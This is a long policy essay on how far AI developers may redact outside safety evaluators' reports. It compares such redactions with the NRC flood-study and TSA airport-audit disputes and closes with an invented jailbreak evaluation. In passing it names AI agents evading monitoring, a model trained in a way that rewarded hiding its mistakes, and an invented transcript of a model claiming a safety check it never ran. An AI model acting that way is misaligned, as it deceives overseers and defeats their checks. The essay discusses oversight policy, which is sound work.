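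There is a good security reason to keep much of the long report private, since a detailed account of how the monitoring works could help anyone trying to evade it, including an AI agent. The two groups also said the project was not meant to give the public full transparency about the system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

Hiding the existence of a redaction is much harder to justify on security grounds. An attacker learns almost nothing from the sentence "OpenAI removed some material from this summary". Without that sentence, readers can't tell whether the evaluators had nothing more to say or OpenAI cut what they said. METR's four criteria don't help a reader who doesn't know that anything is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

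### When a trade secret is the evidence

A reviewer can usually cut a jailbreak from a report without damaging its argument, but a trade secret is harder to remove because the argument may depend on it. For example, if a developer argues that a new model is safe because it closely resembles an old one, the evidence is a comparison of how the company trained them, which its competitors would want to see.

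The only redactions that METR called material in its 2025 review were of this kind. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. It relied partly on "effective compute", an estimate of how much computation the company would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods. The estimate therefore reflects both more computation and better methods.

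A rival could use the figure to learn how fast a company's secret methods are improving. Suppose a company uses five times as much computation for its new model as for its old one, and its methods have become four times as efficient. Its effective compute has risen by a factor of 5 × 4 = 20. A rival may be able to estimate the factor of five from the company's chip purchases. If the company publishes the factor of 20, the rival can divide it by five to find the fourfold gain in efficiency.

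METR thought that Anthropic was right to redact its estimates, but recommended that it summarise what was missing. The final public report therefore says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate. Readers learn what kind of evidence there is, but not whether the increase was twofold or fiftyfold. METR couldn't directly verify the estimate, so the public has to trust both Anthropic's number and METR's judgement of it.

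The same review also included a dispute about training against the model's written reasoning, a practice that METR later credited OpenAI with avoiding. METR asked Anthropic how much pressure of this kind there had been, and Anthropic first answered that it was negligible. Anthropic then looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

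That fact was commercially sensitive because it described how Anthropic trains its models, and embarrassing because the company's first answer to an outside reviewer had been too favourable. It was also evidence about risk, and METR used it to support one of its three significant objections. METR's published review says that there had been some limited pressure. By the time the review came out, about two months after METR officially began it, Anthropic had also published information on the subject in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In this case, at least, a training detail could become public quickly once it mattered to a safety argument.

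The outcome was less satisfactory for Opus 4.6, because readers can see that Anthropic and METR disagree about how much the model had changed but can't tell which is right. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own. METR had seen private information about the changes and thought they might be large enough to make the good behaviour of Opus 4.5 weak evidence about Opus 4.6. The disagreement concerned how Anthropic had scaled up and trained its models, the same subject on which METR had to reword an issue to reveal less.

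METR classed this as a minor issue and said that the redacted information in general had little influence on its conclusions. A future case could be more serious. If the whole argument for releasing a model depended on its similarity to an older one, and an evaluator thought the similarity was not real, the public would have only two opposing assertions to go on.

The rules considered so far don't solve this problem. A rule that protects only information a competitor could use would still protect the effective-compute figure, which a competitor clearly could use. The evaluator can often publish a substitute, such as whether the secret fact strengthens or weakens the conclusion and how much the conclusion depends on it. A rival would learn very little from "We saw the figure, and it made us less confident." That statement is much weaker evidence than the figure, but it stops the developer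 from using secrecy to make an argument look stronger than it is.

Waiting to publish works less well for trade secrets than for jailbreaks, because a training method stays valuable until rivals catch up, and they don't announce when they have. The developer is usually the best judge of whether that has happened, but it loses nothing by saying it hasn't.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators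 seemed to have moved past that demand.

The companies' stated worry was that trade secrets could leak through a published finding or through an evaluator's staff. Reuters describes two precautions under discussion: company employees would watch the evaluators at work, and nobody embedded at one company could work at another at the same time. Both address leaks through staff, which editorial control can't prevent because a person who wants to help a rival can do so without publishing anything. Editorial control is relevant only to secrets in the text, and a right to remove specific passages should be enough to protect those.

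Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. This exception is large because new firms are entering the field. An approval right also lets a company withhold much more than trade secrets, since it can refuse a whole report without saying which passage it objects to.

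OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This doesn't match the terms of the monitoring project it had run with METR and Redwood that summer. OpenAI may have changed its practice since then or regarded that project as a special case.

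"Confidential" also needs a definition. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely demand such terms from the firms they work with, and for most suppliers the terms do the public no harm. But an evaluator's job is to tell outsiders something they don't know, and these terms may require it to get permission first.

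Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a September letter that more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. No law requires the companies to agree. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that leading AI executives signed with President Trump that month, includes independent evaluation but does not explain how it should work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in exchange for their privileged access.

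### What "simply" leaves open

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, calls for publicly reported assessments and warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if access, resources or influence are lacking. In November, after negotiations, Apollo accepted a four-month pilot at OpenAI.

According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

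OpenAI made a similar promise about what Apollo's staff may see. It can withhold information from them if sharing it is technically infeasible, risky for security or harmful to its intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it could be unfavourable.

The word "simply" is a weak point. Suppose Apollo finds that one stage of training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, and the proof is the code that scored the model's answers. The code is confidential, a rival could learn from it, and it makes OpenAI look careless. If "simply" means "only", OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the code because it has a reason besides embarrassment, even if it would have published the same code had the result been good.

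On a stricter reading, OpenAI could request a cut only if it would have requested the same cut after a favourable finding. This reading would give much better protection, but the quoted words don't clearly require it, and they expressly allow OpenAI to request the removal of evidence. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so OpenAI will nearly always be able to cite confidentiality even if it also wants to hide a damaging result. American bans on keeping information secret to avoid embarrassment have the same problem when motives are mixed.

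The clause therefore protects Apollo's conclusions better than it protects the evidence for them. In the example, Apollo could still report that training had rewarded concealment, but that conclusion would be easy to dispute without the evidence. OpenAI could reply that Apollo had misunderstood the code, and Apollo could not publish the code to show otherwise. It could only tell readers that OpenAI had asked for the code to be left out.

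It is also unclear how far Apollo could resist. The word "request" suggests that Apollo can refuse, but UA.News reports that OpenAI will be able to limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support its conclusions.

The rule on conversations with staff gives OpenAI another kind of control. Apollo cannot publish information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo must find a record of the gap or ask OpenAI to confirm it. This guards against publishing rumours and honest mistakes, but it also means Apollo may have to rely on OpenAI to confirm facts that damage OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some incentive to confirm what is true.

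Transluce accepted somewhat different terms for its six-week pilot at OpenAI. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include almost anything Transluce sees. The published terms contain no promise about unfavourable findings, and they forbid Transluce to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

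That ban applies whatever the results are, so OpenAI wouldn't need to show that a finding about an internal model was dangerous or commercially valuable to keep it from the public. Evidence that the model was honest would stay private along with evidence of serious deception, which at least prevents OpenAI from publishing only the favorable findings through Transluce.

Transluce has some protections that make up for this. Its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take a dispute over a redaction to company executives or directly to that committee. Transluce will also report which kinds of access it asked for, which OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The committee can act on a finding that the public never sees, but it belongs to the same organisation as the developer.

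### Objections to the terms, and the case for them

Critics object that OpenAI has too much influence over the evidence before redaction begins. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and gives each group different access. The magazine, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what is under investigation. Control over access can make redaction unnecessary, because evaluators can't report on documents they haven't seen.

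Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made a related objection. According to thezvi, they had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, and they said the new arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators access like that of employees. One of the three researchers, Mikita Balesni, said he had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements despite this promise, and nobody had a good answer.

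The newsletter adds that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make employees tell Apollo less, and rules about redaction can't recover information that employees never shared.

One argument for these terms is that without them, developers would share very little for fear that all of it would be published, and evaluators would go back to testing finished models from outside. METR considers it valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and very reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. Evaluators also need inside access to answer some questions. METR noted that it could not have established from outside whether OpenAI's models were learning to evade its monitoring.

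OpenAI similarly says that it wrote its protocols with the evaluators' input to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. ITPro reported that OpenAI said the access would help evaluators "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Some critics partly agree. Nathan Calvin called the scope of METR's new assessment extremely narrow, but thought the projects were reasonable as a first step towards broader ones.

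Apollo's terms are clearly better than those of the summer's monitoring project, because Apollo can tell readers that evidence is missing and what difference it makes. They are weaker in one respect than Anthropic's practice with Opus 4.6, because Apollo's summary mentions no duty on OpenAI to give a public reason for each cut. Readers therefore may not learn whether a missing passage was dangerous or merely valuable. How useful the terms are will depend largely on whether Apollo uses its right to explain in detail. It would help readers to know that OpenAI had removed the evidence for Apollo's main conclusion, and why Apollo thinks they should still believe it, but not just that "some confidential material has been omitted".

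### Political reasons for silence

If developers can't be trusted to decide what to withhold, a government body could decide instead. It would have no product to sell or trade secrets to protect, but it might have other reasons to withhold findings. WIRED reported in 2025 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had completed a report on an exercise in which researchers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses, but had not published it. The magazine's unnamed sources said the institute feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

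If the sources are right, the American institute withheld its report because it was worried about its political superiors, not because the report would help attackers or reveal a company's secrets. That motive is close to a company's fear of embarrassment in front of its customers. The British institute published unwelcome results about OpenAI's models, which shows that a government evaluator can behave differently. A rule that limits what developers may withhold would not have released the American report, because no developer was withholding it.

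## Have such rules held in other fields when a result embarrassed someone?

In two American disputes from the 2010s, rules against misusing secrecy did little until people outside the agency had the full text. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power stations, blacked out much of a study of flood risks. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, blacked out parts of an audit of computer security at a New York airport. Both agencies said they were keeping information from attackers. The people who wrote or supervised the reports knew what the missing passages contained, and they disagreed.

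### A flood study with the alarming number removed

In 2010 the NRC asked Richard Perkins, a risk engineer on its staff, to lead a study of what would happen to nuclear power stations if dams upstream failed. His team had to decide only whether the problem deserved a fuller investigation. They concluded that it did in *Screening Analysis Report for the Proposed Generic Issue on Flooding* (Perkins, Bensi and colleagues, 2011), which they finished in July 2011, four months after a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan.

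Their most serious example was Oconee, a three-reactor station in South Carolina, 11 miles downstream of the Jocassee Dam. A five-foot wall protected crucial safety equipment there. Duke Energy, the owner, had calculated in 1992 that a complete failure of the dam could put the site under more than 16 feet of water.

The NRC published a heavily redacted version in March 2012 and said the study had not identified any immediate safety concerns. HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims* lists the agency's grounds for the redactions, including proprietary commercial information, harm to an "identifiable private or governmental interest", and danger to someone's life or physical safety.

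That September, Perkins complained to the NRC's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog. In his letter, which a website reposted (Perkins, 2012, *Flooding Nuclear Power Plants Close to Dams*), he alleged that the agency had intentionally mislabelled safety information as security-sensitive, and suggested that the staff's motive may have been embarrassment. According to him, the missing passages quoted official records showing that the NRC had long known of the danger and had failed to act properly.

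HuffPost obtained an unredacted copy in October 2012, so readers can compare some of what the NRC cut with what it left in.

| Subject | Left in the public version | Blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Jocassee Dam fails by itself in a given year | Duke's estimate, 1.3 in 100,000 | The NRC's estimate, about 1 in 3,600 |
| What a failure would do to Oconee | A wave would overtop a second dam, flood the plant and cut off its power | The height of the water and a timeline of events after the dam broke |
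| Fort Calhoun, a station in Nebraska | The water levels at which the plant would lose outside power and then all its normal equipment | The flood level that a dam failure could cause |

The first row is the hardest to defend. Over the 22 years then left on Oconee's licence, Duke's figure implies a chance of about 1 in 3,500 that the dam would fail, while the NRC's implies about 1 in 160. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Duke left out floods that overtop the dam and the NRC's data included them. But both describe how often such dams fail without sabotage, which a saboteur doesn't need to know. Both estimates were in the same passage, and only the reassuring one was left in. That gives a reviewer an unusually clear answer to whether the agency would have cut the same fact if it had been reassuring.

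Still, the NRC left in the next sentence, which gives its own estimate as an order of magnitude larger than Duke's. An official who wanted to hide the disagreement would surely have cut that too. The redaction may have come from someone working quickly through a list of sensitive subjects, with no thought of embarrassment. Either way, it misled readers, because anyone who multiplied Duke's figure by ten would have got less than half of the NRC's real estimate.

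The NRC had a better security case for redacting the flood height and the timeline. An attacker could learn from them how much damage breaking the dam would do and how long the operators would have to respond. But anyone looking for a target could already get the most useful information from the public version, which included the dam's name and the fact that its sudden failure would flood the plant and cut off its power.

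Other cuts protected nothing, because the information was already public. HuffPost found that the NRC had blacked out the heights of flood walls and simple maps of where the plants stood in relation to the dams. According to a footnote left in the public version, the study's maps came from Google and Bing. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, found a ten-minute documentary on YouTube about the building of the dam.

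### The regulator's defence

Scott Burnell, an NRC spokesman, told HuffPost that safety and security issues overlap, and that the line between them may be less clear than it looks to outsiders. This is true of dams, where the height of a flood matters both to engineers who design a wall and to anyone who might want to cause the flood.

The agency also had some legal basis for secrecy. In a letter, the NRC (2013) said it was withholding information that "may be beneficial to terrorists or saboteurs", under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for disclosures that could endanger someone's life. It cited a 2003 case in which a court let another agency withhold maps of the areas that would flood if a dam broke. PEER's *Ruling Vastly Expands Official Secrecy on Infrastructure* describes a later appeals court decision that did the same for two dams on the Rio Grande. PEER, a nonprofit that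 represents public employees who raise environmental concerns, lost that case. A rule based on how harm arises can therefore favour secrecy, even when people who live below a dam would like to see the flood maps.

The NRC's letter concerned a plan for communicating about the flood risk at Oconee. Lawrence Criscione, another NRC risk engineer, had requested the plan, and he argued that the withheld parts were about natural disasters and construction flaws, not terrorism. The NRC's own chief freedom-of-information officer decided his appeal, releasing more of one attachment and withholding the rest. Criscione's next step would have been to sue.

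It is unclear whether other agencies thought the redactions in the flood study were necessary. An NRC spokesman said the agency had coordinated them with the Department of Homeland Security, the Army Corps of Engineers and the federal energy regulator. PEER's *Lawsuit to Ventilate Reactor Inundation Nightmare Scenarios* says that all three had consented to releasing the material. Both statements could be true, since the NRC may have consulted agencies that saw no need for secrecy.

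The critics also objected to the NRC's conduct. Perkins accepted that an agency may withhold information to buy time while it corrects a serious vulnerability. Criscione said he would have accepted secrecy if somebody had been fixing the problem quickly. He thought nobody was, partly because secrecy spared the NRC public pressure to stand up to Duke. According to PEER, the NRC had moved Duke's deadline for protective measures from 2011 to 2016. The NRC and Duke maintained that the plant was safe, and Burnell added that the public can't see every solution. The study says Duke had begun physical changes at the site.

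Lochbaum went further and argued that if the threat had been real, the NRC and Duke would have had to remove it quickly, leaving nothing to redact. This is quite a strong argument about motive but a weaker one for publication, because a neglected vulnerability is no less useful to an attacker. When a developer calls a finding too dangerous to publish, a reviewer could still ask what the developer is doing about the danger and when it will finish.

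### How the dispute over the flood study ended

PEER sued for the flood study and related records in 2013. PEER's *Flood Risk to Reactors Underestimated and Unaddressed* reports that PEER obtained the study and Criscione's detailed letter to the head of the NRC about his concerns through the suit, but that the agency was still withholding parts of other documents. Ash (2014), the NRC officer responsible for information requests, confirmed that the two sides settled in November 2013.

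In its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2017), the NRC told Lochbaum that nine records about the flood risk at Oconee had eventually become public in full, after its experts reviewed them several times in response to repeated requests. The first redactions may still have been honest, because a weakness becomes safer to describe once engineers have dealt with it. But the requesters had to persist for years, and they knew which documents to ask for. An AI evaluation would lose most of its value in that time, because developers replace their models within months.

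The study has fared worse than those nine records. In November 2024 the NRC reviewed it again and kept the original redactions under a new legal label, treating the full file as information about critical electric infrastructure. The public copy still lacked the estimate of 1 in 3,600 that HuffPost had printed 12 years earlier.

When HuffPost asked Perkins, one of the engineers who objected, whether the NRC could have had any legitimate reason for the redactions, he said he was dying to answer but couldn't without discussing what he was forbidden to discuss. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement could likewise know why a redaction is unjustified and be unable to say so.

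Criscione received a minor reprimand for sending his letter to members of Congress without stamping it "Official Use Only". He later alleged that the NRC's inspector general had investigated him and referred him for possible prosecution in retaliation for his disclosures. The Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency that handles whistleblowers' complaints, reported in *OSC Reaches Settlement with Nuclear Regulatory Commission OIG in Whistleblower Retaliation Case* (2020) that the inspector general's office denied wrongdoing but paid him $15,000 to settle. The agency had earlier asked the NRC to investigate his safety concerns and reported the outcome to the White House and Congress, according to its *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants* (2017).

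Perkins had sent his complaint to the agency's inspector general, whose office was supposed to be independent. Some of its former staff already doubted that it was. Scientific American's *Whistleblowers Say Nuclear Regulatory Commission Watchdog Is Losing Its Bite* describes how George Mulley, once the office's chief investigator, examined why a cooling pipe at the Byron plant in Illinois had rusted so badly that a worker's wire brush went through it. Mulley blamed NRC inspectors for not checking the plant's work as its engineers repeatedly lowered the minimum thickness they considered acceptable.

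The office rewrote Mulley's report. The new version put much of the blame on the plant's owner and left out a warning the NRC had received after a similar failure in Spain. It also stayed internal until a reporter requested it. The office stood by its work and described the matter as a disagreement about how to handle reports. Nobody had to claim that Mulley's findings would help an attacker, so a rule about security redactions would not have protected the findings.

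### An airport audit and the agency that judged its own labels

The objector in the dispute over the airport audit was more powerful. He was John Roth, inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, and his office had audited the department's computer systems at John F. Kennedy International Airport. Nextgov's *TSA and Inspectors Tussle Over Redactions in JFK Tech Audit* (2015) reported that most of the weaknesses his staff found involved hazardous temperatures or humidity in computer rooms and missing fire protection.

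TSA labelled several passages "sensitive security information", the category that Congress had forbidden agencies to use to prevent embarrassment. Once TSA applies the label, nobody may include the material in a public report. Roth (2017), in *Transparency at TSA*, gave Congress a timeline of what followed:

- In July 2014 his office sent out the draft, asking for a response within a month.
- In October TSA returned it with the passages marked.
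- In November Roth formally challenged the markings in a memo to TSA's head, John Pistole, and in December he wrote to him again. Pistole never replied.
- In January 2015 the TSA office that had made the markings refused to remove them.

Roth published the redacted report that month. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) announced that he had done so reluctantly, considered the markings an abuse, and had given the full report to the congressional committees that oversee TSA.

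Roth's best evidence was TSA's own past conduct. One passage TSA redacted concerned patch management, the routine installation of software fixes. TSA had allowed similar wording in his office's published reports on the airports at Atlanta and Dallas-Fort Worth. The Dallas report was dated September 2014, a month before TSA marked up the one on Kennedy. It is hard to think of a change in the threat in that month that would explain the difference.

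A TSA spokesperson said the redactions were justified, and the government technology news site MeriTalk reported that one of the agency's guiding principles was that pieces of information can be harmful when combined. This is the mosaic argument again, and it isn't absurd here, because three reports of the same weakness at three airports might show an attacker that the weakness exists throughout the network. If that was TSA's worry, it could have told Roth so in a sentence, and his computer security staff could have judged whether the third report added much to the other two.

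A second dispute, in 2016, went slightly better. TSA asked for redactions in a summary of several airport audits, and Roth's office pointed out that some of the text was already public. TSA answered that information about weaknesses more than three years old didn't need redacting. An age limit makes sense for unpublished weaknesses, since old ones are more likely to have been repaired, but much less sense for published ones, which anybody can look up in the earlier report. Roth's staff then sent a detailed analysis of each request, and nine days later TSA withdrew some of the remaining redactions, but not all.

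TSA backed down completely on at least one other occasion. In a draft on expedited screening, it had marked as sensitive a sentence saying that passengers in the programme needn't remove their shoes or belts. Roth's office showed TSA that its own website had the same information, and the agency agreed to leave the sentence in. Comparing a passage with what is already public seems to be the easiest way to win such an argument, though it doesn't help with a new finding.

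### Why a good policy didn't help Roth

A few months before the dispute over Kennedy airport, Roth had introduced a redaction policy for his own office's reports. He had noticed that parts of the department often asked for redactions just because a document had a label such as "For Official Use Only". Under the new policy, his office would redact information if a law prohibited disclosure, if an executive order required secrecy for national security or foreign affairs, or if the information was part of an open criminal investigation. Any other redaction was at his office's discretion, and whoever wanted it had to explain the specific, actual harm that disclosure could cause.

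This policy has much of what an AI evaluator would want, since it requires a reason for each discretionary cut and leaves the decision to the body that wrote the report. But it didn't apply to the passages that TSA had marked, because a law prohibited their disclosure. TSA could therefore bypass Roth's test by applying its label. An AI developer could bypass an evaluator's policy in the same way if their contract forbids publishing anything the developer calls confidential.

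Roth could only appeal the markings to TSA itself. Under the department's rules, a person who disputes a marking can start with whoever applied it, then go to the director of the TSA office in charge of such markings, and finally to TSA's top official, whose decision is final. Roth told Congress that this process was "structured to ratify" TSA's decisions. It worked even less well than designed for the Kennedy audit, because Roth wrote to the top official but the office that had made the markings answered him.

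The ban on hiding embarrassment doesn't appear to have restrained TSA much either. In remarks quoted by MeriTalk, Roth said a bipartisan House committee report from 2014 had found a pattern of improper labelling because of "agency embarrassment and hostility to congressional oversight". He added that TSA had sometimes labelled information years after an employee disclosed it, to punish the employee. If he was right, people who wanted to obey the rules couldn't have known in advance what they were allowed to say.

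### The covert tests, where the critic accepted secrecy

Roth's office also sent auditors undercover through airport checkpoints to see whether screeners would catch them. Although he had accused TSA of abusing its labels eight months earlier, Roth (2015), in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency "justifiably" classified the results, any analysis of trends, and the specific vulnerabilities.

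He still told the public a good deal. The tests covered eight airports of different sizes, and the results were "disappointing and troubling" at all of them. Technology, procedures and people had all failed, and some layers of security were missing. The testers were ordinary auditors without special knowledge or training, which made the failures worse. He also warned that it would be misleading to play down the rigour of the tests. The department and the subcommittee received the full report.

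The failure rate was supposed to stay secret, and Roth's public statement doesn't give one, but a figure circulated anyway. *Homeland Security Lambasts TSA for Layers of Security Simply Missing*, on the aviation site 50SKYSHADES, put it at 95% for a series of undercover tests reported that summer.

Such a number could help an attacker considerably. Suppose a plot needs four people to get weapons through separate checkpoints, and their chances are independent. If screeners miss half of all weapons, all four get through about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). If screeners miss 95%, all four get through about 81% of the time. "Disappointing and troubling" could describe either rate, so an attacker who has read only Roth's statement can't tell whether the plot is likely to get past screening.

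An attacker also can't measure an airport checkpoint's failure rate by experiment, because anyone caught with a weapon will probably be arrested. An AI model's filter is easier to test, since a user can often try several hundred requests without much trouble. The argument for keeping an exact rate secret is therefore weaker for a filter on a public chatbot than for a checkpoint. It is stronger for the internal monitoring meant to catch an employee stealing a model, because the employee may get only one attempt.

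Secrecy didn't prevent a response in this case. Within 24 hours of seeing the preliminary results, the Secretary of Homeland Security summoned TSA's leaders and ordered an immediate plan to correct the problems. He had the full results and the authority to act on them. But confidential reports don't always have this effect. Roth's office tested checked-baggage screening in 2009 and again in 2014 and found no improvement, although the government had spent more than $550 million in between. He later told Congress that TSA acknowledged the need for change only because of public oversight by his office and congressional committees, and because its new leaders embraced the message.

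### What made the better outcomes better

The dispute over the covert tests ended best. The public learned the verdict, attackers got no official figure, and people with power over TSA saw everything. The dispute over the flood study ended worst. This is partly because a checkpoint's failure rate is dangerous to publish and a dam's natural failure rate isn't, so the testers and TSA had less to disagree about. The arrangements for deciding what to publish also differed.

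Roth's office wrote its own public account of the covert tests. He was bound by the classification, but he chose the words "disappointing and troubling", and TSA couldn't soften them. Perkins worked for the agency that redacted his study, and while writing it he had already had to argue with managers who wanted to leave information out. An evaluator who controls the summary can tolerate fairly heavy redaction of the details. Apollo Research has secured something similar at OpenAI, where it is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

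Written bans on hiding embarrassment mattered less than one might expect. TSA was under such a ban when the House committee found that it had repeatedly labeled information improperly. The NRC redacted the flood study without relying on classification, so the ban in the classification order didn't apply. A ban attached to one label leaves an agency free to use another. It would work better if it covered every ground for withholding, including commercial confidentiality, but someone would still have to enforce it.

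Reasons helped only when they were specific enough to answer. Some of the gaps in the public version of the flood study are marked "(b)(7)(F)", the code for the exemption for danger to life. Criscione could dispute whether that exemption applied to the related documents he had requested, but the code doesn't identify who might be endangered or how. Roth's demand for a specific, actual harm is much better. To withhold the dam's failure rate under that standard, the NRC would have had to explain how a terrorist could use the odds of an accident.

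Nobody who decided the internal appeals was independent of the agency concerned. Roth was independent but could not remove a label. A court could, and PEER's lawsuit produced documents that years of internal argument had not, but judges have also deferred to agencies about dams. Transluce has the right to take a disputed redaction to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than writing to Pistole, if the committee answers, but the committee isn't an outsider either.

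People outside the agencies could test the redactions only when they had something to compare them with. They could compare the airport audit with the earlier reports on Dallas and Atlanta, and the flood study with a leaked copy. The public version of the flood study showed that the NRC had kept Duke's number and removed its own, and the leak supplied the missing number. An evaluator can't count on a leak, so it can deposit the full report with a body that the developer doesn't control, as Roth did when he sent the unedited audit to Congress.

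## How would a reviewer decide item by item, and would two reviewers agree?

Roth and Perkins disputed passages that an agency had already cut. A reviewer with an evaluator's draft has to decide, passage by passage, what stays before publication. Under the candidate rule, the reviewer considers who could use a passage, for what harm, and what it adds to public knowledge. Two reviewers could apply that rule to the same draft and still disagree, and finding out how often requires counting their disagreements.

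### An invented report

In this invented example, an evaluator has three days to test a chatbot before its release. Its testers make 400 attempts to get past the safeguards, 80 on each of five forbidden topics, and succeed 37 times, or 9.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 12.5%). The developer marks ten passages of the draft report for removal, gives a reason for each, and returns the draft on 1 December. The reviewer doesn't work for the developer and can consult specialists.

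| Item | Developer's stated ground | Reviewer's question | Decision | Wording in the public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Invites attacks" | Does it help anyone carry out an attack? | Publish | "The safeguards are not yet strong enough for release." |
| Overall rate | "Tells attackers how long to persist" | Could attackers find this out cheaply themselves? | Publish | "Testers got past the safeguards in 37 of 400 attempts (9.3%; 95% interval 6.8–12.5%)." |
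| Breakdown by topic | "Shows attackers where to aim" | Would the topic's name save an attacker much searching? | Withhold the name until the repair, for at most 60 days | "One of the five topics accounted for 29 of the 37 bypasses. We will name it by 30 January." |
| Working prompts | "Directly enables misuse" | Could someone paste them in and get the same result? | Withhold until the developer repairs the weakness and other companies have checked their models | "We gave the developer all 37 prompts and are withholding them for now." |
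| Transcript with hazardous text | "Dangerous content" | Which lines would be dangerous even without the model? | Withhold those lines permanently and publish the rest | "[We removed 11 lines of technical instructions.] The model then offered to check the user's work." |
| Transcript of the model lying | "Sensitive model behaviour" | What could an attacker do with it? | Publish | The full transcript, in which the model claims to have run a safety check that it never ran |
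| Three-day testing window | "Confidential operational detail" | Would the developer also cut "thirty days"? | Publish | "We had three days to test the model." |
| Unrepaired flaw | "Exploitable" | What is the vaguest description that is still accurate? | Withhold the location until the repair, for at most 90 days | "One safeguard does not always run. We will publish the details by 1 March." |
| Training detail | "Trade secret" | Could a competitor use it to build a product? | Withhold the figures as commercial and publish the direction of the change | "This model had less refusal training than the last one. We saw the figures and think the change weakened the safeguards." |
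| Comparison with a rival | "Misleading and commercially damaging" | Did both models face the same test, and would the developer object if it had won? | Publish, naming the rival | "In the same test, the rival's model failed in 12 of 400 attempts." |

The reviewer keeps five of the ten items in full, removes the prompts entirely, and removes only part of each of the other four. Most of these decisions are easy, but a few are closer than they appear in the table.

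An attacker can learn from the overall rate that a person as skilled as the testers would need about 31 independent tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. But an attacker with that skill could learn the same thing by making the 31 tries, so publishing the rate saves them an afternoon at most.

The breakdown is the hardest item to decide. Testers succeeded in 36% of their attempts on the weak topic and in 2.5% on the other four combined. Anyone already interested in the weak topic would try it and probably succeed within seven attempts, so publishing its name would save them very little effort. The name would be more useful to people with no fixed aim, who would pick whichever topic was easiest. The reviewer withholds the breakdown because a single success on the weak topic could be very serious and the developer expects to finish the repair within weeks. A second reviewer might reasonably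 publish it, because customers who work in that field would want to know about the weakness.

The wording about the unrepaired flaw needs care too. Suppose the safeguard fails to run in one of the product's six features. "One feature has no filter" doesn't describe a method, but an attacker who reads it has to try at most six features to find the flaw. The reviewer therefore uses a vaguer sentence that still warns customers not to rely on the safeguard.

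For the training detail, the reviewer has to weigh the public's interest in knowing it against the developer's interest in keeping it from rivals. Anthropic describes a similar weighing in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, where it redacts commercially sensitive text if publishing it would have no "commensurate public benefit". In the invented report, the public gains a good deal from learning that the developer reduced refusal training and almost nothing from the exact amounts, which a rival could use.

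### Four objections from the developer

The developer replies that the 9.3% figure will attract attackers. This worry is fair while the weakness stays open, since newcomers would need relatively few tries. The reviewer can answer that, under the rule, attention counts for little unless the text also makes the attacker's work shorter. If the developer can finish the repair before the model goes on sale, the reviewer might agree to hold the figure until then. Once customers rely on the safeguard, they need to know how often it fails.

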